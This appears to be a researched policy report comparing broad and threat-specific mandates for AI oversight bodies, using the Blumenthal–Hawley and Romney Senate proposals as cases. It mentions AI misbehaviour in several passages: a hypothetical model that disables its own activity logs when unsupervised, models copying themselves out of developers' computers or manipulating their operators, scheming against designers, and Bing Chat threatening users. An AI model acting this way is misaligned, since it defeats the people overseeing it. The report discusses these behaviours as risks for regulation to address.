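# General-purpose and threat-specific mandates for AI oversight bodies

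## How an oversight body's mandate is drawn

A mandate is what a law, or a government acting on its own authority, instructs a public body to examine, decide and enforce. How to draw one for artificial intelligence became a practical question in 2023, when governments began creating bodies to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most bills count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.

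The designers of an AI oversight body must decide whether to make it responsible for a list of specific dangers, such as help in making biological weapons, or for risks from the technology in general. In the United States Senate, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a broad licensing body in 2023, and Mitt Romney led a proposal in 2024 for a body limited to listed threats. Legislators faced a similar choice when they set up agencies for nuclear power, medicines and commerce, and those agencies have operated long enough that their mandates have been applied to events nobody planned for.

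### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has at least five parts, and a legislature can draw some widely and others tightly, so "broad" and "narrow" are poor descriptions of a whole mandate. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) make a related point about American environmental law in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*. They separate an agency's substantive jurisdiction (the subject it covers) from its functional jurisdiction (the tasks it may perform on that subject), and they fault earlier scholars for neglecting the tasks.

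The hazards covered draw the most attention in an AI body's mandate. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), suggest that policymakers ask whether a proposal addresses accident, adversarial misuse, or loss of control. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the control of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily stop. The usual lists of hazards name cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Those entries describe what a malicious person might do with a model, so they cover misuse well but cover an accident only if it takes the form of a listed harm.

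A coverage trigger determines which models or companies fall under the body's powers. Common triggers include training compute, company revenue and a planned release. A trigger can narrow even a broad mandate, because the body has no authority over a model that doesn't meet the trigger, whatever risks that model poses.

A mandate also sets when the body may act. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides a full oversight regime into three activities: tracking and licensing the hardware, tracking and licensing the creation of models, and licensing their dissemination. Between creation and dissemination, a developer's own staff use the finished model internally, and a law that starts at public release does not cover that use. Other laws apply only after harm, through penalties.

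An oversight body's powers can range from conducting studies to testing models, licensing them and issuing stop orders. A body that can only conduct studies can publish a warning, but to keep a model off the market it needs a licence requirement or the authority to forbid a release.

The procedure for changing a mandate is the easiest part to overlook, but two American regimes in the Institute's memorandum show why it matters. The Commerce Control List names more than 3,000 items that exporters cannot send abroad, or cannot send to certain countries, without a licence. The list is closed, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can amend it, and has used it to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. The Defense Production Act instead gives the President powers over industry for "national defense", a broad phrase whose legal definition Congress has repeatedly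 widened since the Korean War. Officials used the Act to get masks and ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for an order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, that required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Critics argued that a statute about production could not support such a demand. A long list that an agency can amend may therefore adapt faster than a broad phrase that is disputed each time it is put to a new use.

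An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose that a legislature creates a Model Safety Board on these terms:

| Part of the mandate | What the invented law provides | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Any serious risk to the public, for study; biological weapons and cyberattacks, for enforcement | Broad for study, narrow for enforcement |
| Coverage trigger | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Narrow |
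| Moment | From thirty days before a public release | Narrow |
| Powers | Study, testing, and orders that block a release | Broad |
| Change | A minister may add a hazard to the enforcement list if the legislature approves | In between |

The Board tests a model and finds that it switches off its own activity logs when unsupervised. The Board can study this and publish its findings, but it cannot block the release, because loss of control is not on the enforcement list. Another company then trains a model with 10^25 operations that gives competent help with a dangerous pathogen. This hazard is on the list, but the Board still has no power because the model is below the trigger. A third company keeps its most capable model for its own engineers, with no plan to release it, so the thirty days never begin. The Board can examine any risk from a frontier model but can stop only two.

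### Threat-specific, general-purpose and hybrid mandates

A threat-specific mandate limits the body to a list of named harms, such as CBRN and cyber threats. A general-purpose mandate covers risks from a technology or activity without a closed list. A hybrid mandate names some harms as a minimum and sets out a way to cover others. This may be a procedure for adding entries, as with the invented Board, or a catch-all clause at the end of the list that covers unnamed harms of similar gravity.

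General-purpose and threat-specific mandates are not always easy to tell apart. A catch-all clause added to a list of named harms may let a body oversee almost anything, or it may add very little if a court interprets it narrowly in light of those harms. A single named threat can also make a mandate much broader. Loss of control is not tied to a particular weapon or industry, so a body charged with preventing it would have to examine how models behave across nearly every use. A mandate that names biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is threat-specific in form but may be close to general-purpose in practice.

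### Why legislatures write detailed or vague laws

Political scientists study these choices as delegation, in which a legislature hands decisions to an agency with more or less guidance on how to make them. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, compare statutes to blueprints because a specific statute holds officials to the legislature's plan, while a vague one lets them design much of the policy themselves. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, liken the decision to a firm's choice between making a component and buying it. Writing the details takes time and expertise that legislators often lack, but leaving them to an agency risks policies that legislators dislike. So Congress writes tax law in detail, because this lets it grant favours. It has good reason to leave airline safety to specialists, because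 legislators get no credit when flights run smoothly and are blamed when a plane crashes.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the idea on 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law they calculated r, the share of its main provisions that delegated discretion to the executive branch. They also counted k, the number of kinds of constraint in the law out of a possible fourteen, such as expiry dates, reporting duties and public hearings. The constraint term is c = (k/14) × r, and discretion is d = r − c. A law in which 40 of 100 main provisions delegate, with seven kinds of constraint, scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The average score was 0.18, and only nine laws scored above 0.5. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It was higher on complex subjects, though they measured complexity only roughly,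 based largely on how many hearings the responsible committees held.

Legislators' wish to control an agency only partly explains how much detail they write into law (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler 2001, *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*). They also need the skill to write detailed law and the votes to pass it, and they will not take the trouble if they have an easier way to keep the agency in line. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler studied state laws from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They found that legislatures wrote more detail when they were united against a governor of the other party and when their members were more professional. At the federal level, Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, found that Congress passed fewer significant regulatory laws after about 1970 but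 put more into them. The estimated number of regulatory commands per Congress rose from 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008, and Congress spread the work of carrying them out over more bodies.

Frontier AI is complex, which favours a loose grant of authority to experts. It also attracts a lot of public attention, which favours a tighter one. Lavertu (2013) found that, by one measure, statutes on issues with little public attention contained 48 percent more delegating provisions than statutes on issues with a lot of it. All of these studies, however, measure how much guidance an agency receives, not how many hazards it covers. A legislature could fix every procedure of a body that covers all AI risks, or it could name two threats and let the body decide what to do about them.

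### Overlap, capture and mission creep

A new AI body would enter a field where other agencies already work. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) divides authority by exclusivity, which is whether one agency or several hold authority over a matter, and completeness, which is whether the legislature has delegated authority over the whole policy area or only some of it. Overlap exists where two agencies have authority over the same matter, and underlap exists where none has. A threat-specific body risks underlap, because no agency may have authority over a harm that its mandate doesn't list. A general-purpose body risks overlap with the agencies that already regulate medicines, cars or weapons.

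Overlapping mandates lead to duplicated work and conflicting rules, and each agency may do less because it expects the other to do the job. Gersen also describes the benefits of overlap. A second regulator may notice what the first one missed, and an interest group has to spend more to win over several agencies than to win over one.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency is won over in this way and comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Epstein and O'Halloran recount the political scientist Theodore Lowi's view that, as Congress gave agencies more open-ended powers, they came to answer to whichever organised groups pressed them hardest. This view counts against a general-purpose mandate. Other work in Gersen's survey attributes the danger to creating a single agency for a single industry, which gives that industry an especially strong voice. Few companies can train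 a frontier model, so a body that dealt only with them would run this risk whatever hazards its mandate covered.

The evidence that broad mandates lead to mission creep, a body's gradual move into matters its founders did not assign to it, is weaker than the common worry about it suggests. Gersen reports that studies of agencies as empire-builders have produced mixed results, and that agencies sometimes refuse work. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court took up the question in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). An agency may prefer to stay out of a controversial field or avoid a quarrel with another agency. A broad statute allows an agency to act widely but does not ensure that it will, and courts may cut back an agency that reads vague words too generously.

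### Four claims about mandates

Advocates of one kind of mandate or another rely on four claims, which the history of real bodies can test.

One argument for a threat-specific mandate is that a legislature will enact it more readily than a general-purpose one. Legislators who agree on little else about AI can agree that no company should release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But opponents of a regulator may object mainly to licences and stop orders, and a shorter list of hazards would not remove those.

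Supporters of a list argue that it makes the body more accountable, because a court, a committee or a company can check each of its actions against words that elected legislators voted for. Epstein and O'Halloran cite a constitutional version of this argument from the law professor David Schoenbrod, who objects that vague delegation lets Congress stay silent about the costs and benefits of regulation and so disconnects legislators' votes from the resulting law. The best reply is that a list also lets everyone disclaim responsibility for an unforeseen harm that it omits.

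A general-purpose mandate is attractive mainly because it lets a body act as soon as it discovers an unforeseen failure, while a body with a closed list of threats has to wait for the legislature to extend its authority. The Federation of American Scientists paper gives this some support, observing that many institutions are organised around sectors while AI risks cut across them. Gersen's survey adds that legislators tend to leave an agency more discretion when they are unsure what a policy will do and the agency knows better. But a body with broad legal authority may still lack staff, tests or the will to use them, and it may have too many risks to prepare properly for any of them.

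The narrow-first strategy is to create a body with a small, widely accepted mandate in the hope of widening it later. The best argument for it is that a body that does a small job well builds the expertise and trust legislators want to see before they hand over more. The best argument against it is that, once a narrow body exists, legislators can treat the problem as dealt with and leave the mandate alone until a disaster. Gersen describes models in which Congress enlarges an agency's jurisdiction as a reward for good work, but those models assume attentive legislators and an agency that wants more jurisdiction. Later legislators with different views may also shrink the body instead.

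A legislature taking a narrow-first approach can begin with few hazards and strong powers and add hazards later, or begin with many hazards and weak powers, such as study and testing, and add licensing later. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim advise governments to build the capacity to evaluate AI systems first, because they argue that their other recommendations will not work without it. The second approach fits that advice better because it begins with study and testing.

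## The Blumenthal–Hawley plan for a broad licensing body, 2023

The most prominent early plan in Congress for a broad AI regulator grew out of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. By September the two senators had agreed on an outline for an independent body that would license AI developers. The outline did not list specific threats, so the body's mandate was general-purpose.

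### The hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators to regulate his industry. He gave his fullest proposal in a reply to Senator John Kennedy, printed in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke its licence. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would check that each model met them. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, compared such an agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants.

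Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which systems such a law would cover. Altman replied that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, though Congress would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. A capability threshold has a drawback for anyone who wants a general-purpose mandate, because legislators or the agency must first name the dangerous capabilities, which turns the threshold into a list of threats.

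The senators were worried about much more than weapons. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places, and Marsha Blackburn about songwriters whose work had gone into training data. Near the end, Hawley listed lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections as harms. A body limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks would not have dealt with any of these.

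Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, disagreed with Altman about the agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. Under questioning she conceded that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that regulating by use is difficult because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud.

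Hawley doubted that an agency would work because, in his view, regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, answered that lawsuits can take a decade. Blumenthal worried that a new agency would lack expertise. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but that unless they had their own scientists, "you guys will run circles around them".

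### The framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023. The short outline, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, covers licensing, legal liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection.

Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This combines Altman's approach with Montgomery's, since the body could oversee a company because of what its model can do in general or because of what people use it for.

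To obtain a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and it would report on technical progress and on economic effects such as changes in employment. It would also keep a public database of models that had significant failures. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials into jobs at companies they had regulated.

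The senators wanted the body to share enforcement with others. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and they proposed that Congress consider letting state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce the same rules concurrently. Individuals could sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused them other harm that a court would recognise. Congress would also make clear that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The plan thus combined the lawsuits Hawley favoured with the agency Altman had proposed, and the public would have a remedy even if the agency became idle or captured by industry.

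### What the framework left undefined

The framework's largest gap is that it does not specify which risks the body would judge a licence application against. All of the licence conditions concern a company's procedures. Suppose a developer maintains all four programmes, but its own testing shows that the model gives useful help to someone planning an attack on a power grid. The developer has met every condition the senators listed, and the framework leaves open whether the body could refuse the licence, must refuse it, or would have to grant it.

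The senators named harms in the framework's part on liability, which lists breaches of privacy and civil rights and other "cognizable harms". They also urged Congress to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. These harms have identifiable victims, who can go to court afterwards. The framework does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although Altman had raised both dangers in May.

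The plan is also vague about which models would need a licence. The senators gave GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples, but no threshold for deciding whether a model was sophisticated or high-risk enough to be covered. They did not say whether a developer would need a licence before training a model or only before releasing it. The outline has no rule on revoking licences, although Altman and Graham had both stressed that power. It also does not specify the body's budget, leadership or relation to existing regulators.

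Some missing detail is normal for an outline. At the subcommittee's third hearing on AI, on 12 September, Blumenthal told witnesses that neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" over the text and that both wanted detailed suggestions, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *Oversight of AI* (2023). Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, reported that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. But the details missing from the framework are the ones that determine how broad a mandate is. If Congress had enacted the framework as it stood, the oversight body would have decided for itself which hazards to cover.

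Some supporters of the framework asked for more precision. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, argued that licensing required definitions of AI safety, responsibility and harm, and offered its work on a public database of AI incidents as a starting point. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for specific criteria in the eventual bill in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It wanted developers to analyse whether their models could write malware, design biological weapons, replicate on their own or deceive people strategically. It also proposed a fast track for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as models for fraud detection or self-driving vehicles. With those changes, the broad licensing body would have spent most of its effort on a fairly short list of catastrophic threats.

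### Two other broad designs

Other senators were designing broad regulators for online platforms at the same time. In July 2023, Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would create a commission to oversee large platforms on competition, privacy and national security. Dominant platforms would need a licence, which the commission could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had reintroduced Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2023. It would create an expert commission to write rules for digital platforms, with extra duties for those it judged systemically important. At the May hearing, Welch defended the idea by arguing that Congress cannot keep up with technology, and noted that earlier Congresses had set up commissions for the railways and Wall Street.

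These mandates covered at least as broad a range of harms as Blumenthal and Hawley's, but their strictest rules applied to companies with great market power. A small laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers would have escaped those rules. The framework's trigger suited frontier AI better because it did not depend on a company's size. Congress passed neither bill.

### The objections to licensing and the replies

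Critics argued that licences would protect the leading companies. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) pointed out that large firms can afford the paperwork and can lobby for conditions that newcomers cannot meet. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. If a few licensed companies supplied the models behind thousands of applications, one security flaw would affect all those applications, and employers who used the same model might all reject the same job applicant. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way.

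They also doubted that any government could enforce a licence. A malicious developer can ignore the requirement, so officials would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable openly available language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices the critics quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

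These two objections are in tension. If almost anyone can train a capable model for a million dollars, a licence will not keep the market in a few hands for long. They could both be true if honest start-ups stayed out while reckless developers ignored the law, but then only the law-abiding part of the market would be concentrated. Falcon also shows the cost of approaching a level that others had already reached, whereas the frontier keeps moving. Altman testified that few companies would ever be able to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. A licence for those models alone would add little to existing concentration. The concentration objection is more serious for the other half of the framework's trigger, because a small company can build a facial recognition system.

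Altman replied at the hearing that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups and open-source developers. The Center for AI Policy's fast track would serve the same purpose. Neither proposal prevents regulatory capture. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address officials who hope for industry jobs, but not a regulator's dependence on companies for technical knowledge, which worried Blumenthal in May. Graham's preferred model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is not reassuring on this point either, since Congress created it in 1974 by breaking up an agency that critics thought too close to the nuclear industry.

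Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive" step at the September hearing, where he also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. His endorsement supports the claim that a broad licensing body was politically feasible, because it shows that one powerful company did not oppose the idea in principle, but it is poor evidence that licences would be good policy, since critics expected companies like Microsoft to benefit. Blumenthal had remarked in May that industries often welcome rules in general and then oppose each particular rule.

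A licensing body also needs standards to judge models by. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is hard to define standards for a model without knowing its application. A hospital and a games company may use the same model, and a failure that matters at one may be harmless at the other. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that even "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident meaning that officials could apply uniformly.

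Guha and colleagues used biological weapons to show how a rule can miss its target. In one widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that controls on laboratories or on suppliers of raw materials might reduce the danger more than controls on language models. Their comparison used 2023 chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models that followed. Their general point still applies, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model adds to a danger must compare what people can do with and without it.

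Marcus had recommended that the senators model a licence on drug approval. Under approval regulation, a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government bases its licensing decision partly or wholly on the results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is difficult to define and regulators face Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible outcomes.

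Supporters of licensing cited the same uncertainty in its favor. The Center for AI Policy argued that risk management cannot be optional because even leading companies struggle to predict what their next models will be able to do. It wanted the licensing body to examine each developer's safeguards, information security and assessment of dangerous capabilities. Because any detailed standard might be out of date within a few years, it also proposed holding developers strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, if their models caused more than $100 million in damage.

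The disagreement is about what a licence should certify. A body can start licensing at once if it checks only whether a company has a testing programme, but such a licence doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. To certify the model itself, the body would need agreed tests and a passing score, and neither existed in 2023. The framework's conditions were procedural, which made the plan workable but opened it to criticism that it was too weak. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified in September, called audits, assessments and certifications half measures that can leave lawmakers with "the illusion that we've done enough". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* makes the related objection that licensing is insufficient on its own, especially if it covers only models above some scale of capability.

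Two further objections concern the breadth of the mandate. Stanford HAI warned that an AI "super-regulator" could overlap with the many agencies that already have authority over AI, and preferred incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight. The framework contains versions of both, so the dispute was over the licence and the new body. The second objection is legal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that constitutional protection for speech would not rule out model licensing, but that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because it must follow fair procedures before taking that interest away. A licence with no stated grounds for refusal or revocation could be challenged on this point.

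### From licensing to compulsory testing

No licensing bill had followed by the end of 2023. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a body limited to listed threats, and in May a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. The group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. It did not propose a licensing agency, and left legislation to the existing committees. It asked them, among other things, to work out when the government should require a model to be evaluated before deployment.

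Blumenthal and Hawley took up that narrower question on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. It dropped the independent body and the licence from their 2023 plan.

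| Part of the mandate | Framework of 2023 | Bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | No list for licences | Five kinds of "adverse AI incident", and attempts to cause them |
| Coverage trigger | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Moment | Testing before deployment; otherwise unstated | Duty to take part from the first steps towards a training run; ban applies at release |
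| Powers | Licences, audits and enforcement | Compulsory participation, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Change | Unstated | The Energy Secretary may propose a new trigger, but Congress must approve it; the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

The named incidents are loss of control, a risk of weaponisation by a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other adversary of the government, threats to critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. The list has no catch-all clause, but the bill defines loss of control so widely that the mandate is nearly general-purpose. The definition includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read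 literally, that covers a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French. Biological weapons, however, are covered only under weaponisation, and it is unclear whether a lone criminal with no political aim would count as an adversary of the government.

The bill gives the programme extensive access. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values that determine how the model behaves) on request. A company that kept its best model for its own staff would probably have to provide this information too, since the duties begin with preparations for training. The ban is much weaker, because it bars anyone from deploying a covered model without taking part in the programme but does not make deployment depend on the results. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model schemes against its operators, and still release the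 model.

Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on whether to create a new agency, and then update it every year. The programme would also develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might escape their control. The strategy is to start with a narrow mandate and have Congress decide on licences once it has test results.

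Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, points out that the bill provides no new funding and no power to regulate developers. The post nonetheless treats the compulsory disclosures and fines as a regulatory scheme in practice, and warns that it is certain to grow into an active one. The bill's sponsors hope for this expansion. The lack of funding is a reason to doubt that it will happen, because a programme that cannot hire expert testers will have little to show Congress when lawmakers consider widening its mandate.

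The trade publication PYMNTS observed that the bill also ran against the White House's preference for minimal regulation. As of June 2026, the tracking site LegisLetter listed no action on it since the day of its introduction, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Removing the licence and the independent agency did not get the proposal moving, which is some evidence about its political feasibility. But the bill kept both a broad set of hazards and heavy fines, so its lack of progress cannot show which of these legislators disliked. The design has reappeared in a much longer draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which also covers children's safety online. The three section headings in that draft's title on advanced AI match those of the 2025 bill.

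## The Romney plan for a body limited to listed threats, 2024

Unlike Blumenthal and Hawley, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, began with a list of threats. In April 2024 he and three other senators proposed a federal body that would license the most advanced AI models and judge them only on their safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. In December the group introduced a bill, S. 5616, which had a slightly longer list and would have forbidden the new office to require tests for any other risk.

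### The hearing behind the list

Romney and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, led the Senate's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight. The bill's findings cite the subcommittee's hearing of 19 September 2023. In *Opening Statement*, Romney (2023) asked whether the United States should license the most advanced models and, if so, who should issue the licences and who should need one. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that he worried about more than weapons. He spoke of "enormous risks to humanity at large", to national security and to jobs. His instinct was to put one person in charge of "all of the threats", who would hire an expert on each, because he doubted that senators could ever draft the safeguards themselves.

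Seven months before the senators published their plan, the witnesses gave him reasons to begin with something smaller. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, said that existing agencies could in principle handle most uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation could with self-driving cars. But if a company deployed an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed", no part of the government had clear authority to stop it. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, argued that complex systems that work start out as simple ones with "a very clear mission", which lawmakers then carefully expand. Alstott agreed and proposed starting with national security and public safety, because Americans with very different values agree on them.

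Testimony at the same hearing gave reasons to distrust a closed list. Alstott ended his list of dangers with "other threats not yet conceived", and he wanted an office that could spot a category of weapon nobody at the hearing had mentioned and act on it quickly. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, criticised American biosecurity rules for relying on lists. The government controls anthrax because it is listed, but an AI system might help someone design a pathogen that is on no list. Allen's example is a stronger argument against lists of particular items than against lists of broad hazards, since a novel germ is still a biological risk.

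Hassan raised a different danger, that future AI systems might run critical infrastructure and do something nobody intended. She wanted AI that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways". Yet senators also had reasons to limit officials' discretion. When Allen said that agencies needed flexibility in how they share data, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, replied that the idea of bureaucratic flexibility "makes the hair on the back of my neck stand up".

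### The framework of April 2024

Romney published the framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. It came with a letter dated 16 April 2024 to Chuck Schumer and the three colleagues who were leading the Senate's work on AI with him (U.S. Senate, 2024).

The licence would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialised biology model trained with a tenth as many operations would therefore not have needed a licence, although biological weapons were among the listed threats.

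Under the plan, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large customers and verify their identities. A developer would have to notify the oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. It would also need a licence before release, and the licensing evaluation "would only consider" the model's safeguards against the four risks. The senators suggested tiered licences, so that the body could allow a developer to publish a low-risk model openly but restrict a riskier one to customers the developer had vetted.

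The list of threats fills the largest gap in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which set conditions for a licence but did not state what hazard the licence was meant to prevent. A company refused a licence under Romney's plan would know what kind of danger the refusal had to be based on, and a court could check whether it was. However, the body would have to license a model whose only dangers fell outside the four listed threats.

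The senators did not choose a home for the body and offered four:

- an interagency committee like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security
- the Department of Commerce, which could use its standards institute, NIST, and its export-control bureau
- the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with secrets
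- a new agency, on the ground that frontier models pose risks that do not fit existing jurisdictions

The short list of threats made the first three options plausible. Federal departments already employ specialists in each of the four weapons, and the senators proposed that those departments lend experts to the oversight body, which would also hire AI scientists. A body also responsible for jobs and elections could not have borrowed staff so easily.

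### Why the sponsors kept it short

The four acknowledged other risks. Their letter opens with disinformation, fraud, bias and privacy, mentions fears about elections and work, and presents the plan as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on those subjects. They wrote that they chose weapons because any comprehensive approach to AI should also guard against catastrophe, and they cited warnings from the Defense, State and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

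They conceded that a determined person can already find much of the dangerous information online, a point critics of licensing often make. But they answered that the danger grows when one tool gathers the information and a non-expert can get at it with simple prompts. Murdick had been more sceptical at the hearing. He thought the information barrier to making pathogens was already extremely low, and that measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA probably deserved higher priority.

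The sponsors gave their other reasons in a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Romney described the aim as "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI", he hoped "without hampering American innovation". Moran wanted innovators to keep "a competitive edge". The plan covered only models "still yet to be developed", so no company would need a licence for a product it was already selling. In the letter, the senators wrote that new rules must not keep out new entrants, evidently to answer the charge that licences protect the largest firms.

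All of these statements assume a human enemy. The sponsors explained why they put weapons ahead of fraud or job losses, but not why they left out harm that a model causes without anyone asking it to.

The letter also shows how easily a list can omit a threat its drafters have in mind. It describes a researcher who got a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. That is a radiological weapon, and the April list included nuclear weapons but not radiological ones. The senators added radiological threats in the December bill. If the April list had already been law, adding them would have required an act of Congress.

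### A reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that considers smarter-than-human AI a threat to human survival, sent the sponsors a five-page reply on 17 May, the deadline for comments. It called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked them to broaden it.

The Institute objected that the four listed risks all involve someone who sets out to do harm. It argued that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe even if its user was well-intentioned and well-informed, because developers understand these systems too poorly to predict reliably what one will do in a new situation. As a mild example, it cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023, though Microsoft had neither intended nor foreseen this. Its more serious examples came from policies published by OpenAI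 and Anthropic, two of the companies the plan would regulate. Those policies covered what the companies called risks from model autonomy, which the senators' list omitted. A model might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy itself out of its developer's computers, or manipulate the people who operate it.

The reply also objected to when the body would judge a model. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, it can arise during training or while staff test and use the model in-house, well before anyone applies for a licence. In 2023, Alstott had similarly recommended independent assessments before training, at intervals during it and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.

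The Institute asked for these changes:

- tests for risks from model autonomy, during development as well as before release
- security standards that would stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, in addition to keeping thieves out
- authority for the oversight body to change the computing threshold quickly
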